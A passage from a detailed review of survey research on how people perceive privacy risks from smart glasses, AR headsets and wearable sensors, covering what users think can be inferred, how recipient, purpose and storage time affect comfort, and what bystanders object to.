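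Most of the German participants, by contrast, knew that glasses can extract audio. The two surveys covered different people in different countries, but that alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Some of the British participants had good reason for their doubts, though, because software that guesses illness from the sound of a voice makes many mistakes, and an awareness survey will count a well-informed sceptic as unaware.

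### Sensor data and the information derived from it

In *Understanding the Impact of Information Representation on Willingness to Share Information*, Schneegass, Poguntke and Machulla (2019) looked for the same gap in people's knowledge without asking them directly what they knew. They asked 248 people in a web survey to imagine setting up a new wearable and giving an app access to their data. Each person rated how willing they would be to share 15 items, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five items were sensors, each with a short explanation, and the other ten were information that software can derive from those sensors.

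Raw accelerometer data contains everything that software can derive from it, including sleep quality. Someone who understands this and cares only about privacy should be at least as willing to share their sleep quality as the accelerometer data, but participants were often more willing to share the accelerometer data.

| Sensor | Willingness to share | Derived information | Willingness to share |
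|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 3.38 | Step count | 4.00 |
| Accelerometer | 3.38 | Location | 3.16 |
| Accelerometer | 3.38 | Sleep quality | 3.12 |
| Heart rate sensor | 3.22 | Health status | 2.92 |
| Heart rate sensor | 3.22 | Life expectancy | 2.70 |
| Temperature sensor | 3.01 | Training intensity | 3.81 |
| Skin conductance sensor | 2.95 | Stress | 2.95 |

Of the ten comparisons, four significantly favoured the sensor, four the derived information, and two showed no significant difference. Schneegass and colleagues suggest that people react to the connotations of each label. Step counts and training make someone look disciplined, but poor sleep or a short life expectancy could count against them.

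The differences are modest. Accelerometer data scored 0.26 points higher than sleep quality, about a tenth of the standard deviation. Ignorance is also only one possible explanation. The possible recipients were everybody, a community such as a sports group, one particular person, or nobody. Few friends could turn raw accelerometer readings into a sleep score, so a participant might understand the connection and still see the raw data as safer to share with them. An app company could do it, because it has the software. However, people who rated themselves as experts distinguished less between sensors and derived information than the others did, as one would expect if lack of knowledge were part of the cause.

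In *Privacy risks emerging from the adoption of innocuous wearable sensors*, Raij, Ghosh and colleagues (2011) named specific behaviours, such as smoking, drinking and drug use, and asked people how concerned they would be if body-sensor data disclosed them. Participants were most concerned about the disclosure of stress and episodes of conversation, two inferences that had received little publicity at the time. Concern also depended on when and where the sensors had collected the data, and on the participant's personal stake in it.

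Like the 2014 American survey, this suggests that people worry more about a conclusion drawn from a reading than about the reading itself. The German list contained only data types, so it probably understates concern about body signals.

### What phone users think motion sensors can reveal

Phones contain the same kind of motion chip as smart glasses, and people have had years to get used to them. In *Stealing PINs via mobile sensors*, Newcastle University researchers compared what phone users feared with what an attacker could do. In their attack, a script on a web page read the phone's motion and orientation sensors while ten people typed PINs. A neural network picked the right PIN out of 50 on its first try 74% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

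The researchers then asked 60 other people how well they knew 25 phone sensors. They also asked how worried people would be about each sensor if a game with access to all of them were running in the background while the user typed a PIN into a banking app. Participants worried more about the camera, microphone, GPS and fingerprint reader than about the motion sensors. Few could say how a camera or microphone would steal a PIN. Some thought they might say the PIN out loud, and one suggested that the camera might catch its reflection in her glasses.

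The researchers' conclusion that these fears don't match the actual risk is only partly right. An attack using the camera and microphone found 30% of PINs within two tries, while the motion attack found 86%. But people were right to suspect the microphone, even if they couldn't explain why. An attack that combined it with a gyroscope had the highest first-try rate in the researchers' comparison, at 94%.

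Better-known sensors also caused more concern, with a rank correlation of 0.61. This compares sensors with one another, so it doesn't show that better-informed people worry more. Concern barely changed when the researchers explained what each sensor does, and the correlation among participants who had read the explanations was between 0.48 and 0.61. After reading them, one participant was "quite certain" that movement and environmental sensors posed no threat to passwords, although researchers had already recovered PINs using a phone's light sensor. The explanations described what the sensors measure but not what an attacker could learn from them. The one participant who had read papers about such attacks was "extremely concerned".

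Permission prompts probably reinforce this pattern. Many headsets run on Android, and *A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem* (2025) explains that their apps must ask for consent before using resources such as the camera, microphone or location. The main programming interfaces for headsets don't require consent for motion sensors, according to *When VR Meets BCI*, so an app or even a web page can log their data without asking. Users are therefore warned only about the data they already know is sensitive. The consequences can be similar to those on phones, since *Beyond the Headset* describes an attack that recovered private text from head-tracking data.

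### Overestimates, and the missing test of glasses owners

XR users show the same limited awareness. *Privacy in Immersive Extended Reality* (2024) surveyed 464 of them about 18 scenarios and found that they knew little about how finely the sensors record them. The research group's summary, HCI Games' *Privacy Implications of Extended Reality*, adds that this limits what users do to protect themselves. That is plausible, but a one-time survey can't show whether the lack of awareness came first. In interviews for *What are they gonna do with my data?*, 20 VR users also had very different ideas about what the devices collect and why.

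People sometimes overestimate what can be extracted. In *Acceptability of wearable technology for the early detection of dementia-causing diseases*, some participants wondered whether a phone app that collected data in the background had picked up their bank passwords. Most thought criminals would have little use for their health data, which might also help explain why medical data ranked low in the German survey. Some of these participants had mild memory problems, so they may not be typical of people who buy smart glasses.

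Two recent studies involved people who use smart glasses or might buy them, but neither tested whether they knew what could be inferred from the data. Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China, and found that bystanders wanted more transparency and protection than wearers were willing to provide. For *SpeechLess* (2026), eight people wore Ray-Ban Metas for seven days, kept a log and gave interviews. Five reported that people nearby had wrongly assumed they were recording. The researchers asked about talking to an assistant in public, and wearers learn little from a week of doing so about what a company could infer from the recordings.

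Researchers could test owners' understanding by showing them a short recording from their own glasses and asking what a company could work out about them from it. They could then use software to analyze the same recording and compare the results with the owners' answers.

### Whether concern follows perceived feasibility

In Bozkir and Kasneci's results, people seem at first to worry about what they think glasses can do. Most participants thought location, video and audio could be extracted, and those three ranked highest for concern. Participants were divided on whether brain waves could be extracted and on how concerning that would be.

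The full list of twelve types fits this idea less well. The nine types that most people thought possible had an average concern rank of 6.14, and the three disputed types averaged 7.58, so people were less concerned about the disputed ones. But 21 of the 220 ways to pick three types out of twelve give an average of 7.58 or higher. A gap at least this large would therefore appear about one time in ten even if perceived feasibility had nothing to do with concern.

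Among the nine, ranks run from 4.34 for location to 8.63 for virtual objects' states, almost the entire range, so thinking that the glasses can extract something is not enough to make people worry about it. People may also be unconcerned about heart rate without doubting that it can be extracted. In the 2014 American survey, respondents had to suppose that an app had already disclosed their data, and very few were upset about heart rate.

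Brain waves are the best candidate for a real link, and the published figures allow a rough prediction. Their rankings have a standard deviation of 3.86, compared with about 3.0 for the other eleven types. Suppose that half the participants thought brain waves could be extracted, and that this belief explains all the extra spread. The variance between the two groups would then be 3.86² − 3.0², or about 5.9, and the gap between their averages would be twice the square root of that, or about 4.9 places. Those who thought extraction was possible would rank brain waves at about 3.4 on average, and the rest at about 8.3.

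Participants also disagreed about whether the glasses could extract heart rate and body temperature, yet the standard deviations of their concern ranks were ordinary, at 3.01 and 2.95. If concern depended only on belief, people's rankings of these types should have varied more. A better guess is that belief matters only when people think the harm would be serious. One American interviewee compared measuring brain waves to mind reading, a comparison people are unlikely to make about body temperature.

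### What individual answers could show

The group averages cannot settle this, but Bozkir and Kasneci could, because each of their participants answered both questions. A simple model for the rank that person p gives to data type i would be:

rank = α<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>p</sub> + β × possible

Here α<sub>i</sub> is the usual position of the data type, γ<sub>p</sub> adjusts for people who tick "Possible" more often than others, and "possible" is 1 if the person thought the type could be extracted and 0 if not. A negative β would mean that people rank a type higher when they believe the glasses can extract it. Estimating β separately for each disputed type would test the guess about harm, which predicts a large effect for brain waves and little or none for heart rate. With about 500 people on each side of the brain-wave question, the standard error of the gap between them would be roughly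 a quarter of a place, so a gap of one place would be easy to detect.

Even a link between belief and concern would not show that belief causes concern. Participants ranked the data types first and judged feasibility afterwards, so someone who had just put brain waves at the top had a reason to call them possible. People who are fearful in general may also think that anything can happen. One of the phone users could not imagine how the sensors would steal a PIN but said that "the hackers can do everything these days".

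An experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that the glasses have no electrodes and cannot measure brain waves, then ask everyone to rate their concern about each type of data instead of ranking the types. The survey would also need to ask separately whether the device measures the signal, what a company could infer from it and how bad that would be.

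For voice data, part of this is already available, because Kröger and colleagues published all 683 participants' responses on both awareness and concern. Participants also watched a short video on voice analysis. Afterwards they reported only moderate concern, according to ZME Science, but most said they were less likely to use voice-controlled devices than before. Explaining what can be inferred seems to have changed what people intended to do, whereas explaining the sensors to phone users changed little. The voice survey had no comparison group without the video, though, and some participants may have given the answer that the video seemed to call for.

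## How recipient, purpose and storage time change concern

Participants in Bozkir and Kasneci's ranking had to guess who would receive their data and for what purpose. In an earlier survey, Bozkir and colleagues told 1,015 participants the recipient, the purpose and how long an app would store the data. Participants were much less comfortable when friends or colleagues could see the data, or when the purpose did not benefit them. Keeping the data in the company's cloud instead of on the device made almost no difference. Storing it indefinitely affected their comfort only for some kinds of information.

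### Eleven inferences in 54 versions

The survey used vignettes, short scenarios whose details vary between respondents so that researchers can see which details change the answers. Each vignette described a personal assistant app, on either AR glasses or a smartphone, that could work out one of eleven attributes of its user: activity, alertness, body mass index, cognitive load (how hard the mind is working), depression, gender, a heart condition, location, personal identity, sexual preference or stress. Bozkir and colleagues chose these attributes because eye-tracking research suggests that eye movements, combined with what a person is looking at, can reveal them.

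Every question had the same form. How would you feel if the app could determine a certain attribute from data that the device collects, share the data with a certain recipient and store it for a certain time? Answers ran from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 5 (very comfortable), so a lower score means more concern. The researchers varied three details at random:

- **Purpose:** a sentence before the question described either a use that the researchers expected people to find beneficial or one they expected people not to. A third of the versions had no such sentence.
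- **Recipient:** the data went to the app's cloud, or to a service that friends, work contacts, the app company's employees or the public could access. The sixth version did not mention sharing, and the researchers assumed that participants would take this to mean that the data stayed on the device.
- **Storage time:** one day, one month or indefinitely.

This gives 3 × 6 × 3, or 54, versions for each attribute. One complete vignette, closely paraphrased, reads as follows:

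> Suppose the assistant app on your AR glasses tells you that you may have a heart condition and should see a doctor. How would you feel if the app could detect your heart condition from data the glasses collect, pass those data to a service your work contacts can use, and keep them for a month?

In the version meant to be unwelcome, the app instead tells the user's insurer and employer about the condition.

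After exclusions, the study had 504 participants in the United States and 511 in Germany, all recruited through Prolific. Each person answered eleven questions about glasses and the same eleven about a phone. Beforehand, 93 other people had rated how beneficial or harmful each purpose was, and the researchers used these ratings in their analysis. On average, these raters scored each "beneficial" text higher than its counterpart, although for a few attributes, such as gender in Germany, the difference could be due to chance.

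Only the introduction to the glasses mentioned eye tracking, describing them as able to understand where the wearer looks. The questions did not mention it, so the answers are about conclusions drawn from a device's data, whichever sensor supplied it.

### Which inferences people minded most

The table shows average comfort for each attribute. The "all versions" column combines glasses and phones, and the other three columns are for glasses only.

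| Inferred attribute | All versions | No purpose given | Beneficial purpose | Non-beneficial purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual preference | 1.88 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 1.66 |
| Personal identity | 2.07 | 1.89 | 2.42 | 1.84 |
| Depression | 2.24 | 1.96 | 2.48 | 2.25 |
| Activity | 2.30 | 2.38 | 2.99 | 1.55 |
| Location | 2.39 | 2.15 | 2.91 | 1.98 |
| Cognitive load | 2.42 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 2.21 |
| Body mass index | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.68 | 2.31 |
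| Heart condition | 2.47 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 1.75 |
| Gender | 2.49 | 2.78 | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| Stress | 2.63 | 2.38 | 2.95 | 2.50 |
| Alertness | 2.86 | 2.55 | 3.37 | 2.71 |

Overall, no attribute reached the neutral score of 3. People were least comfortable with inferences about sexual preference and identity, and most comfortable with those about stress and alertness. Individuals differed a lot (standard deviations between 1.05 and 1.34). Bozkir and colleagues did not test whether the differences between attributes were significant.

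The order also depends on the scenarios the researchers wrote. When people were given no purpose, identity and depression scored lower than sexual preference, and gender was the least worrying attribute. Sexual preference comes first overall partly because both of its scenarios were unpopular. In the "beneficial" one, the app estimated whether someone the user liked was attracted to them, and people were slightly less comfortable with that than when they were given no purpose.

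Two of the attributes are medical conditions. With no purpose given, people's comfort averaged 1.96 for an inference of depression and 2.57 for an inference of a heart condition. Grouping both as "medical data" hides this difference, which may be another reason such data is hard to rank.

### What the inference is for

For all eleven attributes, people were more comfortable with the purpose that the 93 raters had found more beneficial (p < 0.0001). The gap between the two purposes was largest for activity (2.99 and 1.55) and a heart condition (3.09 and 1.75).

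Those two gaps do not reflect purpose alone. In the unwelcome activity scenario, the app reports the user's productivity to an employer or school, and in the heart scenario it informs an insurer and an employer. The question then specified its own recipient, so some participants read about two recipients, or about a report to their employer followed by a question that implied no sharing. Location is a cleaner test because neither text mentions another person. Comfort averaged 2.91 when the app used location for hands-free navigation and 1.98 when it used location for targeted advertising.

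People were less comfortable with inferences of alertness, depression and stress when they read no purpose than when they read either of the two stated purposes, but more comfortable with inferences of gender and sexual preference. These results are harder to explain, because one would expect answers without a stated purpose to fall between the other two.

The earlier ratings may explain this. On average, raters had found even the "non-beneficial" uses of alertness, depression and stress data somewhat helpful, such as an app that keeps suggesting ways to improve the user's mental health. They had found both uses of gender and sexual preference data somewhat harmful. Comfort therefore seems to have depended on whether people themselves saw a use as beneficial, not on whether the researchers had intended it to be. The ratings also mean that the regression is only approximate for these five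 attributes, because it scored the version without a purpose halfway between the other two on benefit and treated that score as neutral.

Even a purpose that people welcomed usually raised their comfort only to about neutral. Average comfort was above 3 in just two cases, an app that warns drivers and cyclists of hazards and one that advises seeing a doctor.

### Who can see the data

Bozkir and colleagues used ordinal regression, a method for answers that come in ordered steps, to separate the effect of the recipient from the other factors. The results can be expressed as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from keeping the data on the device. An odds ratio of 0.32 for friends, for example, means that if half the participants would choose one of the more comfortable answers when the data stays on the device, about 24% would do so when friends can see it.

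The table compares sharing data with each recipient to keeping it on the device, and storing data indefinitely to storing it for one day. The ratios come from the published regression coefficients.

| Inferred attribute | Friends | Work contacts | Public | Company's employees | App's cloud | Stored indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual preference | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.41 | 0.98 |
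| Personal identity | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Depression | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Activity | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Location | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Cognitive load | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Body mass index | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Heart condition | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
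| Gender | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Stress | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.03 | 0.67 |
| Alertness | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

People were significantly less comfortable about every attribute when friends, work contacts or the public had access to it. Access by the company's employees had the same effect for every attribute except sexual preference, which made people uncomfortable whoever received it. Similarly, participants in Lee and colleagues' study were much less upset when data went only to an app's server than when it went to other people.

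By contrast, people were about as comfortable with the app's cloud as with the device, with no statistically significant difference for ten of the eleven attributes. They were more comfortable with the cloud for sexual preference (p = 0.017), but this probably means little, because eleven independent comparisons would produce at least one result below p = 0.05 by chance about 43% of the time. Bozkir and Kasneci's later survey also found no detectable difference between the device, the user's own server and the cloud.

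People were much more concerned about a company's employees receiving their data than about its cloud receiving it, although employees run the cloud and the two descriptions could refer to the same arrangement. Bozkir and colleagues suggest that computers may seem less judgemental than people, but they did not ask participants for their reasons. The word "employees" may simply have made participants picture somebody looking at their data.

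Respondents found public access less off-putting than access by friends for all eleven attributes, and less off-putting than access by work contacts for ten. Most of these differences are small enough that each could be due to chance, and the same people answered all the questions, so the consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the pattern makes sense for information such as stress or alertness, which matters more to a manager than to a stranger.

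The same reasoning would predict that location is different, because a stranger can use it to find someone, and the 2014 American survey had suggested the same. But in this survey, public access reduced comfort with location about as much as it did for depression or stress. This is some evidence against the idea that location ranks high whenever people imagine strangers receiving it. This survey included no questions about recorded speech, so it cannot show how location and speech would compare.

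### How long the app keeps the data

Storing data for a month instead of a day did not reduce comfort for any attribute. Indefinite storage significantly reduced comfort for five attributes: stress (p < 0.0001), depression and body mass index (p < 0.01), and cognitive load and location (p < 0.05). These effects were smaller than those of who received the data. The largest drop was for stress, where average comfort on glasses fell from 2.73 with one day of storage to 2.45 with indefinite storage.

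Bozkir and colleagues expected concern to differ consistently between the shortest and longest storage times, but concluded that the effect depends on the attribute. One possible reason is that these five attributes change over time, so a long record reveals a pattern that a single reading does not. Gender and sexual preference usually change little, and the effect for them was almost exactly zero. Alertness does not fit this explanation, because it changes by the hour, yet indefinite storage hardly affected concern about it.

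### Glasses, smartphones and the concerns people raised themselves

People were about equally comfortable with glasses and smartphones. For any attribute in either country, the averages for the two devices differed by less than a tenth of a point. Bozkir and colleagues found this unexpected because phones are much more familiar. They suggest that few participants had experience with smart glasses, or that the inferences were worrying enough to outweigh any effect of the device. The study's design may also have contributed, since everyone answered the same eleven questions twice and people tend to answer repeated questions consistently.

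After each set of questions, participants could write down what else the assistant might do that would make them uncomfortable. For glasses, they mentioned health most often in both countries, 54 times in the United States and 65 times in Germany. They mentioned video and audio recording 84 times in total, and social relationships or contacts 67 times. Only 22 people mentioned gaze or eye tracking, slightly fewer than the 25 who mentioned having their thoughts read.

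Health may have come first partly because participants had just answered questions about depression and heart conditions. The researchers excluded mentions of those two conditions, but the questions could still have led people to think of other illnesses.

In the written answers, 58 people mentioned their surroundings or bystanders when writing about glasses, but only 22 did when writing about phones. Most of the 58 were in Germany. The ratings could not show this difference because all eleven rated questions were about the user.

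### Country, gender, age and experience

People in Germany were less comfortable than people in the United States with eight of the eleven inferences, all except alertness, location and identity. The largest difference in average comfort was 0.3 points, for body mass index on glasses (2.60 in the United States and 2.30 in Germany). Bozkir and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including stricter privacy law in Germany and resignation among Americans who feel they have little control over their data.

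In the earlier studies, German participants ranked location as their top concern, while American interviewees accepted its collection. Nationality probably does not explain this disagreement, because it made no detectable difference to how Germans and Americans felt about location when they answered the same question (p = 0.47).

The two samples were not well matched, though, because Prolific could provide a sample that reflected the population's age, sex and ethnicity in the United States but not in Germany. The Americans were 44 on average and the Germans 30. The regression adjusts for age, which affects some of the results. For stress and activity, the two countries' averages were nearly identical, and country had no significant effect when it was the only factor in the regression.

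The p-values for differences between groups of people are probably too small as well. Each participant gave two answers per attribute, one for each device. The published standard errors are about what 2,030 independent answers would produce, so the analysis seems to have counted each of the 1,015 participants twice. In the worst case, where everyone gave identical answers for both devices, the true standard errors would be 41% larger. The country difference for stress would then lose significance, but the other seven would remain significant.

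Men were more comfortable than women with all eleven inferences, and these differences would remain statistically significant after the same correction, though only barely for depression. The difference was largest for body mass index, where men had almost twice the odds of giving a more comfortable answer. The 19 non-binary participants were much less comfortable than women with an app that infers gender (odds ratio 0.30), although the group is small.

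Older people were more concerned about information on their activity, depression, heart conditions and stress. For heart conditions, the odds of a more comfortable answer were about a third lower for someone 30 years older. Bozkir and colleagues think this may be because older people are more likely to have such health problems. Most of the evidence comes from the American sample, because the German one included few older people.

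The 96 people who had owned AR glasses were more comfortable than the rest with ten of the eleven inferences. People who spent more time on their phones were also slightly more comfortable with every inference. In Bozkir and Kasneci's survey, by contrast, people who had owned XR glasses were less willing to use them. The two findings about ownership are compatible, since someone can give up on a headset because it is heavy or has few apps without worrying much about its data.

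### The 2019 survey on sharing eye-tracking data

Steil and colleagues, whose experiment with 20 readers tested how to hide identity in gaze data, also surveyed 124 people about sharing such data. The researchers recruited respondents through Facebook, WeChat and mailing lists, and first showed them slides explaining eye tracking. The respondents came from 29 countries, their average age was 28, and two-thirds had a postgraduate degree. They rated their agreement on a scale from 1 to 7, and the percentages below combine the three levels of agreement.

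Willingness to share eye-tracking data depended heavily on its purpose. About 81% would share it for early detection of diseases such as Parkinson's, and 71% to control a display without their hands, but only 19% would share it so that a service could learn their interests and guide their shopping or steer advertising. When asked which inferences they would allow to improve a service, 47% agreed to age and 44% to mood and emotions, compared with 19% for sexual preference and 18% for identity. Sexual preference and identity were also the two most worrying inferences in the later survey.

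Answers also varied widely depending on who would own the data. Around 80% of participants would share it if they kept it themselves in a home cloud or if a research institute held it. That fell to 55% for a government health authority, 23% for a well-known international company and 9% for a private company in a foreign country. These differences qualify Bozkir and colleagues' later finding that people hardly distinguish between the device and the cloud. Their study mentioned only the app's cloud, whereas Steil and colleagues made participants consider which organisation would be in charge.

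Storage time also had a much clearer effect in 2019. Agreement was 39% for a day, 29% for a week, 24% for a month, 12% for a year and 6% for keeping the data forever. Participants saw all the options together, so they could easily treat a month as worse than a day. In the later survey, each participant saw only one storage time and had nothing to compare it with. The 2019 figures probably show which rule people would choose from a list, while the later results show how much the rule stands out among other details in a description.

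### Did earlier comfort with eye tracking come from ignorance?

Studies by Lee and colleagues and by Gallardo and colleagues had found people less worried about eye tracking than about several other kinds of data. Bozkir and colleagues suspected that many of those participants did not know what eye movements can reveal, so their own survey told people which attributes software can infer. Comfort was below neutral for every attribute. They conclude that people are generally concerned when they know what software can infer.

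The results are consistent with that idea but don't test it. Every survey question about eye-tracking data named the attribute to be inferred, even in the version that gave no purpose, so there is no baseline to show that naming it made people more worried. Every question also mentioned storage, and most mentioned sharing, either of which could have lowered comfort on its own. The scores can't be compared with those of the earlier studies either, because those used different scales, scenarios and participants.

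The 2019 survey provides better evidence because the same people answered both kinds of question. Eighty-three of the 124 agreed to share their raw gaze or pupil positions over time, but only 22 agreed to let a service use eye-tracking data to identify them. At least 61 people therefore agreed to share the raw data but not to be identified, although raw gaze data can help to identify a person. Steil and colleagues call this an information gap. However, the identity question came before the raw-data question, so participants had already read that software might use their eye movements to identify them. They either did not make the connection or thought that the recipient of the raw data would not identify them.

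*Visceral Notices and Privacy Mechanisms for Eye Tracking in Augmented Reality* (Otoo, Blue and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that asked 34 people, whose average age was about 21, about sharing their gaze data before and after they saw it. An AR headset showed them their own gaze, either as a line trailing behind the point they were looking at or as a pair of floating eyes. Afterwards they were less willing overall to share the data, but 47% were still comfortable sharing it in raw form. They also saw versions that software had blurred, and 70% to 76% were comfortable sharing two of these.

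The study had no comparison group, and the display showed participants where they had looked but not what a company could infer from it. Before participants first gave their views, they heard a short presentation that listed sensitive inferences among the risks. The drop might have been larger if they had known less at the start.

In *User Comprehension and Comfort with Eye-Tracking and Hand-Tracking Permissions in Augmented Reality*, Cheng, Sim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 280 people who had never used AR. Respondents found the privacy implications of granting access harder to understand than the usefulness, and in some cases they were comfortable partly because they had misunderstood what they were allowing. But nearly half of Otoo and colleagues' participants stayed comfortable after seeing their own gaze data, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

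### Social norms and trade-offs

Bozkir and colleagues interpret the effect of purpose using privacy calculus, the theory that people weigh the benefits of giving up data against the risks. The hazard warnings and the navigation aid fit this theory well, as does the 2019 survey, in which most people said they would share their data to detect a disease.

Contextual integrity explains the same results differently. Under this theory, an app that tells an employer about a heart condition breaks the norms for health information, even if the app is useful. The theory also explains why people reacted so strongly to sharing with friends. Someone may happily tell a friend that they are stressed, but in the vignettes an app shares the information for them, which changes the terms under which the friend learns it.

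The two accounts would disagree about an inference that offers a large benefit and breaks a norm. Neither survey tests this well, because neither measured how large each participant thought the benefits and risks were. Inferring sexual preference comes closest to a test, since comfort stayed around 2 or lower whatever the purpose, but participants saw little benefit in the scenarios they read.

Privacy concern also depends on where the data is recorded. In the 2019 survey, 49% of respondents would share eye-tracking data recorded in a car, 33% at home and 6% in a restroom. The benefit to the user would be similar in all three places, but the norms in a restroom are different. Wang and colleagues, who studied camera glasses, concluded that context was the main influence on whether people found the technology acceptable. They argued that contextual integrity should also cover whether a device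 should be sensing at all. Most of Bozkir and colleagues' vignettes did not specify a place.

All of these percentages and averages come from answers about imagined situations. Most participants in the 2025 survey had never owned AR glasses, online panels attract people who are comfortable with technology, and stated concern often predicts behaviour poorly. Bozkir and colleagues add that a real app can look helpful while mainly collecting data for profit. Participants could take the stated purpose, recipient and storage time as true, but users of real apps usually can't check them.

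## What people near the wearer object to

Bystanders can't turn off features on someone else's glasses, and they often don't know there is anything to object to. Surveys suggest that they mind having their faces and feelings analyzed more than they mind the camera itself, and that they mind this analysis most when the wearer is a stranger.

People usually have to hold up a phone to film with it, but someone wearing smart glasses only has to look. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* found that 20% of American adults were very confident they could recognise smart glasses in public, while 22% were not at all confident. Two-thirds of people under 30 were at least somewhat confident, compared with 29% of those aged 60 and over. Noticing that the glasses are recording is harder than recognising them. The blog post *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces,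 Not in Public* quotes the New York Times reporter Brian X. Chen, who took 200 photos and videos with Ray-Ban Metas on trains, on trails and in parks. Nobody looked at the recording light or confronted him.

People objected to camera glasses well before the current models. When Google released Glass in 2013, a light came on during filming, and the wearer had to touch the frame or speak a command to start. Bars banned it anyway, and people called its wearers "Glassholes". Google partly withdrew it in 2015 and dropped it in 2023. In *Securing Bystander Privacy in Mixed Reality While Protecting the User Experience*, Corbett, David-John and colleagues (2023) argue that public perception hurt Glass, because it was too limited to do much of what people feared, though they also blame its cost and marketing. In 2014, Tamara Denning, Zakariya Dehlawi and Tadayoshi Kohno interviewed people who were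 near someone wearing AR glasses. Wang and colleagues cite the interviews as evidence that recording made bystanders uncomfortable.

### Analysis worries bystanders more than the camera

O'Hagan, Saeghe and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Enhancing Technology and Everyday Augmented Reality*, asked 102 people about eleven things that a stranger's AR headset might do nearby, separating use of the camera from what software does with its pictures. Each came with a description and a video or picture. Two were simply using the camera and using the microphone. The other nine included identifying people, guessing traits such as age or sexuality, reading emotions, measuring a pulse from a distance and making a 3D model of someone's body.

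About three-quarters of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about each of the five activities just listed and about "augmented perception", which includes zooming in on people and picking out speech in a noisy room. General use of the camera or microphone was not among these six activities. Most respondents were neutral or unconcerned about a stranger's headset changing how they look to the wearer or removing them from view. O'Hagan and colleagues suggest that Snapchat and Instagram filters have made such changes familiar, and that people accept effects that don't use personal data.

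More than half of the respondents had not known that a headset might read emotions or measure a pulse. Like the German survey participants, who were split over whether glasses could extract heart rate, they knew more about the sensors than about what could be inferred from the data. O'Hagan and colleagues recruited mainly through XR forums and mailing lists, and 80% of their respondents were under 35, so the respondents were probably better informed than most people. By the end of the survey, about 55% were less comfortable with AR headsets than before, although the survey had no comparison group.

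Respondents also chose whether a headset should include them or leave them out by default, and whether they should be able to change that setting. When the wearer was a stranger, more than 80% wanted the headset to leave them out of 3D capture and of readings of their emotions or body. They were more lenient with friends and with strangers who had accessibility needs, such as a visual impairment. This fits contextual integrity, since their answers varied with the recipient even though the headset collected the same data. Some would also trust police officers or medical staff with data that they would refuse to other strangers.

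About half of the people asked were more worried about a headset than about a phone doing the same thing, at least for the six most worrying activities. One explained that you can see someone holding up a phone, but a headset "can blend".

### How bystanders and wearers differ: 525 people in China

O'Hagan and colleagues also asked the same respondents to imagine wearing the headset. They would tell bystanders about as much as they would want to know as bystanders who had consented. When they imagined being bystanders who had not been asked for consent, they wanted to know more, and for the most invasive activities nearly half wanted to see everything the headset was doing in real time. People therefore seem to hold others to a stricter standard than themselves, at least when nobody has asked permission.

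Wang and colleagues measured this difference with two separate groups in China, 232 wearers and 293 bystanders. Only 23% of the "wearers" had used camera glasses. The rest were potential buyers. The researchers found these buyers through enthusiast groups and brand communities, and recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists. Both groups saw pictures of the products and an explanation of the recording light, then answered questions about six scenarios on seven-point scales.

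The table shows how much more concerned bystanders were than wearers in each scenario, and how many bystanders would put up with the recording without doing anything.

| Scenario | Bystanders' concern minus wearers' | Bystanders who would do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Street, travel video with companions | 0.51 | 10–15% |
| Shopping mall, among strangers | 0.72 | 10–15% |
| Meeting room, with colleagues | No significant difference | 35% |
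| Hospital, among strangers | No significant difference | 10–15% |
| Private party, with friends | 0.79 | 10–15% |
| Gym, among strangers | 0.42 | 10–15% |

Bystanders were most concerned in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26), where their presence alone can reveal something about them. Wang and colleagues write that concern was nearly two points higher in sensitive places than in public ones, but the difference can't be that large given their own averages. Bystanders averaged 5.07 over all six scenarios, so the other four must average about 4.9, half a point below the gym.

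The wearers rated recording as reasonable everywhere, with scores above the neutral 4 that ranged from 5.92 on the street to 4.17 in the gym. They also worried about its effect on bystanders, especially in the sensitive places, so wearers and bystanders differed more about a party than about a hospital. The comparison is approximate because bystanders rated concern for their own privacy and wearers rated their concern about affecting others.

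Across all six scenarios, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would take some defensive action, although Wang and colleagues' abstract links this range to sensitive places. The 65% comes from the meeting room, where people may feel they can't object in front of colleagues. In the gym, the hospital and the party, the figure was 85% to 90%.

Most of these actions are mild. Between 52% and 80% would avoid the camera, and 31% to 51% would show their displeasure without speaking. Between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop, and 31% to 39% would ask them to delete the recording. At most 13% would complain to someone in charge. People can react in these ways only if they notice the recording. In the *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* survey, only 8% of adults in the United States said smart glasses had changed how they behave in public, though many respondents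 may never have met anyone wearing a pair.

### Where the gap is widest

Wang and colleagues asked bystanders what they would want from wearers, and wearers what they would be willing to provide. The questions covered five kinds of information (the purpose of the recording, its content, who receives it, how long the wearer keeps it and whether AI analyses it) and five protections (notification, face blurring, a ban on sharing, automatic deletion and prior consent).

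Across all scenarios, wearers and bystanders differed significantly on only two of the ten items, information about sharing and prior consent. Their average scores for information and protection did not differ significantly (p > 0.12). The paper's conclusion that bystanders consistently want more than wearers will give is therefore too broad. Wearers were about as willing to blur faces or delete recordings as bystanders wanted them to be, but less willing to ask first and to be open about where the images would go.

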